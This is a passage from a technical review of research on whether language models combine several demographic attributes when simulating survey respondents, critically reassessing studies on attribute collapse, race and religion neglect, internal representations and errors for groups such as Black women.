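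The corrected index may still be too high because the calibration leaves out some random variation. Its artificial pairs reuse the measured single errors and add new variation only to the pair. In a real contest, the answers for A, B and the average American also vary from call to call, which makes the sum less accurate. If all four sets of answers vary equally and independently, the gap between the pair's error and the corrected sum varies about twice as much as the calibration allows for.

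Rennard and Xypolopoulos did try doubling the variation, though in the uncorrected contest, where GPT-4o-mini's index fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Another of their checks also suggests that noise raises the index. When they doubled the number of people Mistral 7B simulated for each question, its index fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

They also looked separately at about 26,000 contests in which the two single errors were nearly at right angles, to rule out a statistical artefact. Weights are hard to estimate when two errors point in similar directions. The weights in these contests were still lopsided, with the larger one making up a median of 82% of the total, which was still 1.02.

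This rules out the artefact but not the shared error. Suppose attribute A adds no error of its own, so its error is just the shared one, (1, 0), and B changes the error to (0, 1), which is at right angles to A's. A model that combined A and B perfectly would have an error of (0, 1) for the pair, which gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. The evidence from right angles would be stronger if the shared error were small in those contests, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos do not report its size there.

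A contest on shifts removes any error that all personas share, because the model's answers for the average American are subtracted. If GPT-4o-mini combined attributes by addition, its shift for a pair would equal the sum of its two single shifts. The sum won only 9.3% of these contests, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimate that it would have won 29.7% for a perfectly additive model with the same random variation. For real people, on the same pairs and questions, the sum won 44.4%, compared with an estimated 49.3% under perfect addition.

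This is the best evidence that GPT-4o-mini underuses the second attribute. It doesn't depend on assumptions about the model's errors, and the gap between 9.3% and 29.7% is large.

But random variation makes the exact size of the gap uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's answers to two identical requests differ by an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.119, which is about as large as many of its shifts. The 29.7% figure is probably too high because it again allows for variation in the answers for the pair but not in those for the single attributes or the average American. Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran one wave four times, and averaging those runs before the contest would give a less noisy result.

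On this evidence, models probably give the second attribute less influence than it has on real people's opinions, but it is much less certain that they use only one attribute's worth of information.

### Adding log-odds instead of probabilities

A model might combine two attributes properly and still fail a test based on adding probabilities. Suppose half the population agrees with a statement, and a model gives 99% agreement for people with attribute A and 90% for people with attribute B. In log-odds, the shifts are 4.6 and 2.2. Adding them gives 99.9% for people with both attributes. The model has used B, but B adds only 0.9 percentage points because agreement for A alone is already near 100%.

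This matters most when answers are nearly unanimous, as they often are when researchers read letter probabilities or ask for one person's answer at a time. It matters less for the main test, in which the model divides 1,000 imagined respondents among the options. The contests with other readouts therefore provide weaker confirmation than their similar win rates suggest.

There is also a theoretical reason to add log-odds. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) starts from the assumption that attributes are independent of each other among people who give the same answer to a question. It follows that

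log p(answer | A and B) = log p(answer | A) + log p(answer | B) − log p(answer) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The method builds this rule into the model instead of relying on a prompt. Each attribute value, such as being over 65, gets its own small set of trained weights, and the system activates and sums the sets that match a person's profile. Training adjusts the active sets together, so they can partly compensate when attributes are not independent.

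### The effect of an attribute alone and in combination

Another test for combination is to compare how much an attribute changes a model's output on its own with how much it changes the output when other attributes are present. If the effects are additive, the two amounts should be the same.

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for empathy instead of opinions. They gave four models 300 short accounts of emotional experiences and described each one's supposed writer by culture (eight options), gender (four) and age group (six). Any of the three could be left blank, which gives 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas. The models had to identify the emotion in each account and reply to its writer.

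The results were mixed, as these examples from Llama 3 70B show:

| Attribute and outcome | Effect alone | Effect in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Male, on the anger the model perceives | −0.005 | +0.003 |
| Female, on the anger the model perceives | +0.007 | −0.006 |
| Confucian culture, on the anger the model perceives | −0.035 | −0.041 |
| Aged 55 or over, on exploration of feelings in the reply | −0.667 | −0.003 |

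The effect of being 55 or over almost disappeared when the persona also included a culture and a gender. The effect of Confucian culture did not shrink. The effects of gender changed sign, but they were so small to begin with that this means little.

The vanishing effect of age may have a simpler explanation than collapse. Malik and colleagues measured each attribute alone by comparing a persona with only that attribute to a prompt with no persona. The difference includes any effect of describing the user at all, such as a change in style. In the combined test, the other attributes usually provide a description already, so that part of the effect disappears. GPT-4o-mini's replies became less empathetic with nearly every persona, which suggests that having any persona matters. A smaller effect is also not necessarily a mistake, because there were no human data on how these combinations should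 affect the answers.

Attributes can also lose most of their effect on opinions and decisions. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to choose between two answers. They measured how far changing one attribute moved the log-odds, both when a short statement gave only that attribute and when the attribute was part of a long, detailed profile.

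In six base models, which are text predictors not yet trained as assistants, the attribute kept only 2% to 10% of its original effect. In three Qwen models from Alibaba that had been trained as assistants, it kept about 9% to 12%. It would have kept 100% if the attributes' effects had added fully in log-odds.

So large a drop could come from competition between attributes, the longer prompt, or where the attribute appears in it, and Zhou and colleagues note that their test cannot separate the first from the other two. Some of the drop may also be reasonable. If a profile already describes someone's values in detail, their age adds less information about their opinions than it would alone, as it does with real people. The effects inside profiles were also so small that numerical rounding distorted some of them. When Zhou and colleagues reran the base version of Qwen2.5 with more precise arithmetic,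 the retained effect fell from 5.4% to 3.3%.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of competition. Zhou and colleagues combined a country, either the United States or India, with a personal preference, such as a liking for risk. After Qwen2.5 was trained as an assistant, the country had about half as much effect when the preference was relevant to the question as when it was not (a ratio of 0.47, compared with 0.98 before the training). But the same training raised the relative influence of country in Qwen3.5, so training a model as an assistant does not always cause this competition.

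### Evidence from personas with many attributes

Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini their personas of 31 attributes but withheld, for each question, the three attributes that had explained most of the model's answers. This removed only about half of the variation that the persona had explained. If the model could use only one or two attributes, very little of that variation should have remained.

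The remaining attributes made up for only 14% to 19% of the missing ones' contribution. GPT-5-mini must therefore have used more than three attributes across the whole set of personas, but it might have used only one or two for any given persona, if these differed between personas. Some of the values in these personas were close to the survey questions, so the result may not apply to race, party and age.

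No other researchers seem to have directly replicated the contest yet. The closest independent test is *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 13 open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers wrote 10,000 Indian personas with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. The models rated each persona on 82 questionnaire items, and the researchers also combined these ratings into nine scores for traits such as extraversion and anxiety.

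They predicted the ratings with a regression that gave each attribute its own effect and included no interactions. Then they checked whether the average ratings for each pair of attributes differed from the prediction by more than expected by chance. Of 738 pairs, an average of 22 (3.0%) did so on the trait scores and 55 (7.5%) on the individual items. The results for DeepSeek were similar, at 11 and 56.

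The models' ratings were close to additive for most pairs, but this does not necessarily contradict Rennard and Xypolopoulos. Every persona contained all six attributes, so the test cannot compare the effect of one attribute with the effect of two. A model that used only caste would still pass, because the regression would give the other five attributes effects of zero.

The result is evidence against the idea that models follow gender for some personas and religion for others. Such switching would produce interactions, because the effect of religion would depend on the person's gender. If it were common and had large effects, Rahul and colleagues should have found many more interactions. But they could have missed weaker ones. In trials with artificial data, their test found 84% of the planted interactions, each as large as one standard deviation of the regression residuals. Models may also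 combine attributes differently when they rate someone's personality than when they answer as that person.

Rahul and colleagues also tested some combinations more directly by changing only two labels in a persona. They compared the ratings with neither label changed, with each changed separately and with both changed. Changing a rich Brahmin (a member of a high-ranking caste) into a poor working-class Dalit (a member of a group historically treated as untouchable) produced a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 open models. The models rated the Dalit persona as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the separate effects of caste and class predicted. The main test had missed this combination because too few of the 10,000 personas had both labels.

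## Which attribute the model follows

If a model uses little more than one attribute of a Black Republican persona, it matters which one. Ignoring race does little harm on a question where Black and white Republicans agree, but a lot where race divides people more than party does. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that the attribute a model follows is almost random, except that models systematically discard race and religion. But a purely random choice would produce much of this apparent discarding.

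### Identifying the retained attribute

As described above, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared a model's error for a pair of attributes with its error for each attribute alone. When the error for one attribute alone was smallest, they treated that attribute as the one the model had retained. They then checked which of the two attributes matters more for real people's answers to that question, meaning the one whose group has the larger total variation distance (TV) from the population.

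Suppose Black respondents' answers to some question differ from the population's by a total variation distance (TV) of 0.15, and Republicans' answers by 0.08. Race is then the stronger attribute. If the model's error for Black Republicans is more like its error for Republicans than its error for Black respondents, the model has retained the weaker attribute, party.

The retained attribute was the stronger one in 53.3% to 57.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some attributes are stronger more often than others, and models retain some more often, so the chance rate is not exactly 50%. To estimate it, Rennard and Xypolopoulos shuffled the labels for the stronger attribute 500 times within each survey wave and each kind of pair, such as race with party. This gave 50.4% to 52.2%, so the models beat chance by three to seven points. Party accounts for nearly all of this margin. Models retained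 party 54% to 62% of the time when it was the stronger attribute and 42% to 47% when it was not.

These figures suggest that which attribute the models follow has little to do with which one matters more, but the method may also be making mistakes. It always picks one attribute, even if the model used both or neither. The two single errors also share a large component, so small random differences can change which attribute it picks. For the collapse index, Rennard and Xypolopoulos used artificial pairs to estimate how a perfect combiner would score. They give no such estimate for this measure, so we don't know how far below 100% a model that always followed the stronger attribute would score.

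### Race and religion compared with gender

For each attribute, Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted how often it was the stronger one among real people from how often the models retained it. A negative gap means that models retained the attribute less often than real opinion warrants. Across the five models with full coverage, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Attribute | Gap |
|---|---|
| Race | −9.5 |
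| Religion | −5.0 |
| Income | +3.0 |
| Gender | +12.5 |

The gap for race was negative on all 15 topics. It was −11.4 even in the survey about racial issues. For GPT-4o-mini, they also broke the gaps down by value:

| Value | Gap |
|---|---|
| Jewish | −23.0 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Mixed-race | −19.3 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Catholic | +3.9 |
| Protestant | +6.4 |
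| White | +16.3 |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models drop minority identities in particular. But a model that picked one of the two attributes at random, with equal probability, would also produce gaps like these. It would retain every attribute half the time, so an attribute that is stronger in 70% of cases would have a gap of −20, and one that is stronger in 35% would have a gap of +15. The actual retention rates are close to half. They stayed roughly between 43% and 53% when the researchers grouped the contests by kind of pair, while the share of cases in which an attribute was stronger ranged from 22% to 78%.

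A model that kept one attribute at random would also appear to favour white personas, because a majority cannot differ much from a population that it largely makes up. If 70% of people are white, and 60% of white people and 40% of everyone else agree with a statement, overall agreement is 54%, which is six points from the figure for white people and 14 points from the figure for everyone else. "White" will therefore seldom be the stronger attribute, meaning the one whose group differs more from the population.

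Small samples probably widen the gaps for minorities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos chose the stronger attribute by its measured distance from the population, apparently without correcting for sampling noise. For a group of 100 respondents, noise alone can produce a distance of about 0.07, nearly as large as the average real shift for race or religion. Jewish and Asian respondents will therefore sometimes count as the stronger group by chance. This will rarely happen with men and women, who have thousands of respondents.

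The gaps are good evidence that models fail to give race and religion the extra weight they should have, but weak evidence that models drop these attributes in particular.

On the two waves that the newest models answered, the gap for race was −7.3 for the older models, −6.2 for GPT-5.5 and −8.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap for religion was −3.0, −1.7 and −3.1, respectively. Gender had a surplus of only 2.3 points for the older models and a one-point deficit for GPT-5.5, so the 12.5-point figure depends heavily on the subjects of the other surveys.

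### Why party looks dominant

A second comparison gives better evidence that models neglect race and religion. For each pair of attributes, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked which attribute's simulated shift was closer to the simulated shift for the pair. This uses no human data, so each attribute would win 50% of the time by chance. Age won 63% of its contests, race 39% and religion 35%. Race and religion lost to every other attribute.

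Party beat race in 73% of contests and religion in 72%, but it lost to age, education and income. It looks dominant beside race and religion mainly because those two lose to every other attribute. A researcher who tested party only against those two would wrongly conclude that it overrides everything else.

The strength of an attribute on its own does not explain these results. Here are the average shifts when the persona had just one attribute:

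| Attribute | Real shift (TV) | GPT-4o-mini's shift (TV) |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |
| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |

Party moved GPT-4o-mini's answers more than any other attribute on 12 of the 15 topics. Among real people, religion was the strongest attribute on most topics, race on crime and the economy, and party only on political subjects. If the model always followed the attribute that was strongest on its own, it would have followed party over age, and race at least slightly more than gender. However, the difference between race and gender is small, and GPT-4o-mini's shift for gender may be mostly random variation.

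Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that models treat race and religion as sensitive, and that this reflects norms in the training text. That would fit the results, but they did not test it. A test could compare race with an attribute that shifts opinion just as much but that nobody considers sensitive.

### Studies that find ideology strongest

Other researchers report that political ideology influences simulated people the most. This is consistent with the Pew result, because the seven attributes in the Pew test did not include ideology and the other studies measured different things.

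*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 500 personas with six attributes: age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. The models read 131 disputes from a Reddit forum and rated on a five-point scale who was more to blame. Ideology and personality produced the largest differences in the average rating. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author of the post least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class made no significant difference. These results show how much each attribute changes a model's answers when the others are also present, but not whether real people with those attributes differ as much. The personas did not mention race or religion.

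Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors*, had GPT-4o judge whether social media posts were offensive, using personas that each had one attribute: age, gender, race, ideology or drug use. Conservative personas flagged fewer posts than liberal ones, by 4.6 standard deviations. The difference was 2.2 between Black and white personas and 0.9 between women and men. These differences are inflated because every conservative persona had the same prompt and only the model's random variation separated their answers, so the ranking of the attributes is more informative than the sizes of the differences.

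Giorgi and colleagues also tested whether some attributes overwhelm others. GPT-4o wrote answers to questions on subjects such as immigration and policing, first with one attribute in the persona and then with all five. For each attribute, the researchers checked whether the same words distinguished the groups in both sets of answers. According to *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026), ideology seemed to drive the answers most and gender least.

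Gender had the least influence of any attribute, yet models overused it in the Pew test. These findings can both be true because gender has very little effect on most real opinions. The comparison also unfairly favors ideology over race or age, because telling a model that someone is conservative comes close to telling it what they think about immigration.

### The order of attributes in the prompt

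A model might simply follow whichever attribute comes first. Rennard and Xypolopoulos always listed attributes in the same order, so they reversed it for one survey wave and two models:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 708 | 767 |
| Same attribute retained in both orders | 76% | 88% |
| First-listed attribute retained, usual order | 48% | 46.9% |
| First-listed attribute retained, reversed order | 52% | 54.1% |

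The order of the attributes has almost no overall effect on which one Gemma and Claude follow. Gemma retained the attributes that usually come first 48% of the time, whether they were placed first or second. Claude retained them 46.9% of the time in first place and 45.9% in second. If the models followed whichever attribute came first, they would retain it well over 50% of the time in both orders.

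The 76% and 88% are less informative because both runs used the same survey answers to calculate the pair's error, which makes the same winner more likely whatever the model did. Rennard and Xypolopoulos reasonably attribute the remaining changes to near-ties, but they don't report how often the winner changes when the same prompt is repeated.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, is an obvious suspect, because it is where developers discourage models from stereotyping. To test this, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared three versions of the task on Llama 3.1 8B:

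- the base model, with a prompt that looks like a database of survey records
- the instruction-tuned model, with the same prompt
- the instruction-tuned model, with its normal chat format

The database prompt contained two completed records, about weather forecasts and commuting, and then an unfinished record for the persona. A base model can complete such a record without having learned to follow instructions. Mistral 7B provided a smaller check of the first two conditions, on two survey waves. The table shows the gap between retention and real importance, in percentage points:

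| | Base model's gap | Change after tuning | Smallest reliably detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, race | −10.8 | +0.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama, religion | −5.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, race | −7.3 | −1.2 | 5.8 |
| Mistral, religion | −3.6 | +1.9 | 5.3 |

The last column gives the change the test would have detected 80% of the time. Switching Llama to the chat format made almost no difference either (0.0 points for race and −0.4 for religion).

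The gaps were present before instruction tuning, and tuning did not change them much on average. But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the race gap runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points, so tuning might have made the gap a third larger or removed over 40% of it. For religion in Mistral, the smallest detectable change is larger than the gap, so the test might have missed even the complete removal of the gap.

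The coin-toss problem also affects the comparison between the base and tuned versions. If both chose at random, both would show the same negative gap for race, because the gap would come entirely from the human data. The comparison would correctly find no change, but there would be no suppression to trace to the training text. Repeating the comparison with simulated shifts would avoid this problem, since the random baseline there is 50% for every attribute.

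Even if the suppression is real, results from two models with seven or eight billion parameters can't show where it arises in GPT-5.5 or Claude, whose base versions are not public. Rennard and Xypolopoulos make no claim about those models. They also treat all training after the base model as one stage, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of training on example answers from those of training on people's preferences.

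### Memorised survey tables

A rival explanation for collapse is that models repeat memorised results for single-attribute groups. Santurkar and colleagues published such results for these Pew questions in the public dataset OpinionQA.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos give four reasons to reject this explanation. The best, already described, is that collapse was no more common where a model's single-attribute answers were most accurate.

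They also point out that the single-attribute answers are too inaccurate to be copies, with errors about two to four times their noise benchmark. This rules out word-for-word recall, but the model may still have learned roughly how Republicans usually answer.

Their third argument is that the published tables cover every attribute, so copying them could not explain why models follow other attributes over race and religion. That would be true if models had learned all the tables equally well. But news reports might break polls down by age or party more often than by religion, and a model would then learn some tables better than others.

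The last and weakest of the four arguments is that base models show the same gaps with a prompt that looks nothing like OpinionQA. Models memorise published text mostly during base training, so we should expect memorisation to affect base models too. A model can also recall a fact when the prompt doesn't use the fact's original format.

Exact copying is therefore very unlikely. It is harder to rule out that models have learned a lot about what Republicans think but very little about what Black Republicans think, and so answer for Black Republicans as they would for Republicans in general. That would be a cause of collapse rather than an alternative explanation.

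### What happens inside the model

A model might not encode the fact that a Republican persona is also Black, or it might encode this but not use it when answering. Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied only prompts and answers, so their work doesn't show which happens. Other researchers have looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

Researchers can read at least some attributes from a model's activations. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found that more similar political perspectives have more similar activations. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, 2026) trained simple predictors on activations for 22 demographic groups, and the predictions matched real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own answers did. It also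 found components that respond selectively to particular groups, and changing these components changed the models' answers. But a model that can represent Black people and Republicans separately may still fail to account for one of these attributes when simulating Black Republicans.

The closest work on combinations is *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), which studied 169 groups in the Pew data, each defined by two attributes. Robbani measured how much each pair of groups of the same kind differed in their real answers, then gave Mistral 7B a short description of each group and measured how much the model's activations differed. If the model represents the groups realistically, groups that disagree more should also have activations that are further apart.

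Robbani also replaced the whole persona in survey prompts and measured how far the answers moved, as a percentage of the model's total error:

| Attributes | Correlation between internal and real differences | Effect of replacing the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% |
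| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% |

The correlations come from the best of 1,024 attention heads, components that move information between words. They are corrected for the upward bias from picking the best head. Pairs that include race have the weakest correlations, and these also depend on wording. For race and religion, one head's correlation was 0.16 with one description and 0.45 with another. Race and religion were also the weakest pair in three versions of Qwen3 8B.

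This fits the idea that models handle race and religion badly, but it does not show that Mistral encodes both attributes of a pair. A head that distinguished people only by party could still have a correlation well above zero for age and party, because party accounts for part of the real differences. The correlations also come from prompts without a survey question. When a question was included, the correlation at one fixed head fell from 0.59 to 0.17 for race and party but rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion.

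Mistral did not necessarily use the attributes it represented well internally. Education and income had one of the best correlations but the smallest effect on answers, while race and ideology had one of the worst correlations and by far the largest effect. This also fits the studies that found ideology influential. Robbani then copied activations from one group's prompt into another's, one layer at a time. Only the effect for race and ideology survived a strict statistical correction. Each test used just 12 pairs of groups, and changing a single layer could have missed information that several layers carry.

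Robbani's results also suggest caution about the hidden knowledge that Jahanparast and colleagues found. A predictor based on one head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey than Mistral's own answers. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still, and the predictor was almost useless for ranking groups on a particular question. Most of its advantage came from information about how people in general answer the question, rather than how the groups differ.

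Models can encode an attribute without showing it in their output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), stating a user's race or gender changed the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise but barely changed the reading level of their replies. That study tested one attribute at a time, on a task other than opinion simulation. Failing to find an attribute in one part of a model also doesn't prove that it is missing, since *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal units.

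None of this work settles whether the model never encodes the dropped attribute or encodes it but does not use it. To find out, researchers would need to take cases where a model appears to drop race, test whether race can be read from its activations separately from party, and then alter only the race information to see whether the answers change.

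## Errors for particular combinations

A model may simulate some combinations of attributes well and others badly. The only way to find out which is to compare its answers with those of people who share the combination. Two detailed studies have made this comparison for race and gender, and both report distinctive errors for Black women. Their results are less clear than they first appear. A finding about one very narrow group may also depend on one or two people.

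### Gender and race in opinions about climate change

Kim and colleagues copied their personas from 978 respondents to a US survey on climate change in December 2024. Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, answered 20 questions as each person. The researchers scaled all the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means most concerned about the climate, and used regression to measure how the error varied with the person's attributes.

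White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same group, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models simulated women as more concerned than men in all three groups. With other attributes held constant, they understated women's concern relative to men's by 0.030 for white respondents and overstated it by 0.042 for Black respondents.

It is uncertain whether the models reversed the pattern among Black Americans. That would require Black women in general to be less concerned than Black men, and Kim and colleagues did not test this difference separately. If the models gave the same gap between Black women and Black men as between women and men overall (0.021), the gap in the survey was about −0.02, or 0.06 of a step on a four-point question. The survey had only 105 Black respondents, and the estimate of 0.042 has a standard error of 0.021, so a gap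 that small could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the gender gap is smaller among Black than white Americans and that the models do not reproduce this. The errors for the two groups differ by 0.073, or about 3.2 standard errors. However, the same regression tested 33 interactions between race and another attribute, with no correction for multiple comparisons. We would expect one or two to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and three did. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0015, and the p-value here is almost exactly that. Kim and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory.

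The models overestimated women's concern relative to men's when the persona included only gender, but underestimated it when the persona included other attributes as well. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the interaction between gender and race, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the reversal occurred even when the persona included only gender and income.

Errors for Black respondents as a whole may not be stable either. With full personas, the models overestimated their concern by 0.030 compared with white respondents. In an earlier test on the 2017 and 2021 rounds of the same survey, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 underestimated it.

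### Very conservative Black respondents

The most striking errors appeared when Kim and colleagues added ideology. For very conservative Black respondents, the models' answers were 0.19 too low for men and 0.05 too high for women. For very conservative Hispanic respondents, they were 0.10 too high for men and 0.14 too low for women.

The survey had 105 Black respondents and 89 very conservative ones. If race and ideology were unrelated, about 105 × 89/978 ≈ 10 people would be both. Kim and colleagues do not report the actual number, but their averages reveal the proportion of women. The average error for very conservative Black respondents of both genders was −0.155. If w is the share who were women, then

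0.05w − 0.19(1 − w) = −0.155,

which gives w ≈ 0.15. Allowing for rounding, women made up 12% to 17% of the group. That would fit one woman among six to eight people, or two among 12 to 16. The result for very conservative Black women therefore probably describes one or two women.

The interaction is nevertheless statistically significant at the 5% level (0.198, with a standard error of 0.082). The standard errors account for correlation between one person's answers, but this method badly understates the uncertainty when an effect depends on one or two people, because the regression can fit their average almost exactly. The Hispanic result has a smaller p-value, but by the same calculation it would rest on only about 12 people, counting both genders. Neither result is enough to conclude that models get these groups wrong in general.

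### Black women's ratings of offensive comments

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) studied ratings of texts instead of survey opinions. Their human data came from 971 annotators who used a five-point scale to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails or the intimacy of tweets. They ran 23 open models on the same texts, first without a persona and then with personas that gave one or two of gender, age, race and education. They took each rating distribution from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

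The study measured how well a model's ratings matched a group's with a score based on the Wasserstein distance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible. It compared the model's score for each group before and after adding a persona describing that group. A negative change means the persona made the model worse at representing the group.

For instruction-tuned models rating offensiveness, the main results were as follows, with average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

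| Persona | Real group compared with all annotators | Change in the models' rating | Change in match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |

The drop of 0.087 for Black women was the largest in the study, as if 35% of the ratings had moved one step further from those of real Black women. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even though many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When Occhipinti and colleagues resampled both annotators and models, the 95% interval ran from −0.132 to −0.051. Rewriting the personas as interviews made the match worse for instruction-tuned models, although it had slightly improved survey answers in the tests by Lutz and colleagues.

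A persona can worsen a model's match with a group even if it shifts the model's ratings by the right amount. Suppose that a model without a persona rates comments 0.10 above the overall human average. Black men's ratings are about 0.06 above that average, so the model's ratings are only about 0.04 too high for them. If a persona correctly raises the model's ratings by 0.06, they become 0.10 too high for Black men.

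The Black man persona raised offensiveness ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, yet the match with people's ratings fell. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the more a persona raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more its match tended to fall (a correlation of −0.93), which suggests that the ratings were already too high. For politeness, the models' ratings were too low without a persona, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any increase helped. Personas tended to improve the match for politeness, although only five of the 11 tested moved the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference.

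For Black women, the shift itself was also too large, by 0.043. Most of this excess seems to come from gender. Real men and women gave almost the same offensiveness ratings, but the models treated women as more easily offended.

### Why changes in match need not add up

Occhipinti and colleagues report that the change in match for a pair of attributes does not equal the sum of the changes for each attribute. On offensiveness, for example, the separate changes for Black people and women add up to −0.109, while the change for Black women was −0.087. This doesn't show whether the models' answers were additive, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried to test.

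Changes in match can fail to add up even if both real and simulated answers add up perfectly. Here is an example with invented average ratings, in which all annotators average 0.40 and so does the model without a persona:

| Group | Real | Model with persona | Error before | Error after | Change in match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Black people | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
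| Black women | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The model adds 0.05 for women, 0.10 for Black people and 0.15 for Black women, so its answers are additive. The real differences are also additive, at 0.10, 0.00 and 0.10. But the changes in match for women and for Black people add up to −0.05, while the change for Black women is +0.05. This happens because match measures the size of an error but not its direction, and opposite errors can cancel in a combination. Each change in match also involves a different group of real people.

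The rating changes that Occhipinti and colleagues publish do allow a test of whether the models used both attributes. We can compare the personas of women and men, first with no race given and then within each race. If the effects are additive, the difference should stay the same. On offensiveness, it was:

| | No race given | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' rating as a woman minus rating as a man | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.041 |

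The effect of race also persisted when gender was added. Ratings as a Black person exceeded those as a white person by 0.106 when no gender was given, 0.088 for men and 0.099 for women. If the models had followed only one attribute for each text, chosen at random, all these differences should have roughly halved when both attributes were given. The effects on politeness and intimacy ratings were smaller, but each also kept at least half its strength, and usually more.

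This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Rennard and Xypolopoulos that models use little more than one attribute. The evidence is less subject to chance than their contest, because averaging over thousands of texts removes most of the random variation that can decide a single comparison. But the figures are averages over several models, so some models may have behaved differently, and rating a comment is a different task from answering a poll. On these tasks, at least, the models mostly kept the effects of both race and gender, though often at the wrong size.

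### Stereotypes about a group

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) covers far more combinations than the previous two comparisons, but it addresses a different question. It compares how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups defined by several attributes. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated white, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

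The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a human baseline of about 0.32. That baseline compares people's ratings of different traits, so it does not measure noise the way splitting respondents in half would. The models also matched people much less closely for some groups than for others. In every model, a ratio comparing match quality across groups fell below four-fifths (a threshold used in US employment law) for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

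These ratings show how models describe a group such as Black women, rather than how they answer as members of that group. A model could reproduce the public's stereotypes of a group perfectly and still be wrong about that group's opinion on taxes. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about silicon sampling, though it matters more if models rely on such stereotypes when they adopt a persona, as the exaggerated offensiveness ratings for women suggest they sometimes do.

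### Are unusual combinations harder?

Models seem likely to do worst on people with unexpected combinations of attributes, such as Black Republicans. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found a clear effect of this kind in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos found none. The two studies measured very different things, so both could be right.

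Liu and colleagues created personas that each combined one of six demographic attributes (liberal, conservative, Black, white, male and female) with one of 60 opinions from Pew surveys. A persona counted as unusual if people with the attribute were less likely to hold the opinion, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. Seven models wrote short statements as each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the persona's stated opinion or the opposite one. GPT-4's judgements agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

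The share of statements that supported the stated opinion was:

| Subject | Usual personas | Unusual personas |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average difference was 9.7 percentage points. GPT-3.5 did best overall, but even its score fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics. The persona stated the correct answer, so the models were failing to follow an explicit instruction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the demographic attribute. All seven models are several years old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

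Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave only demographic attributes and compared the model's answers with survey results. Their measure of an unusual pair is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

the share of people with both attributes divided by the share expected if the attributes were unrelated. The lowest value, for pairs such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans, was 0.14, so these people are about one-seventh as common as chance would predict.

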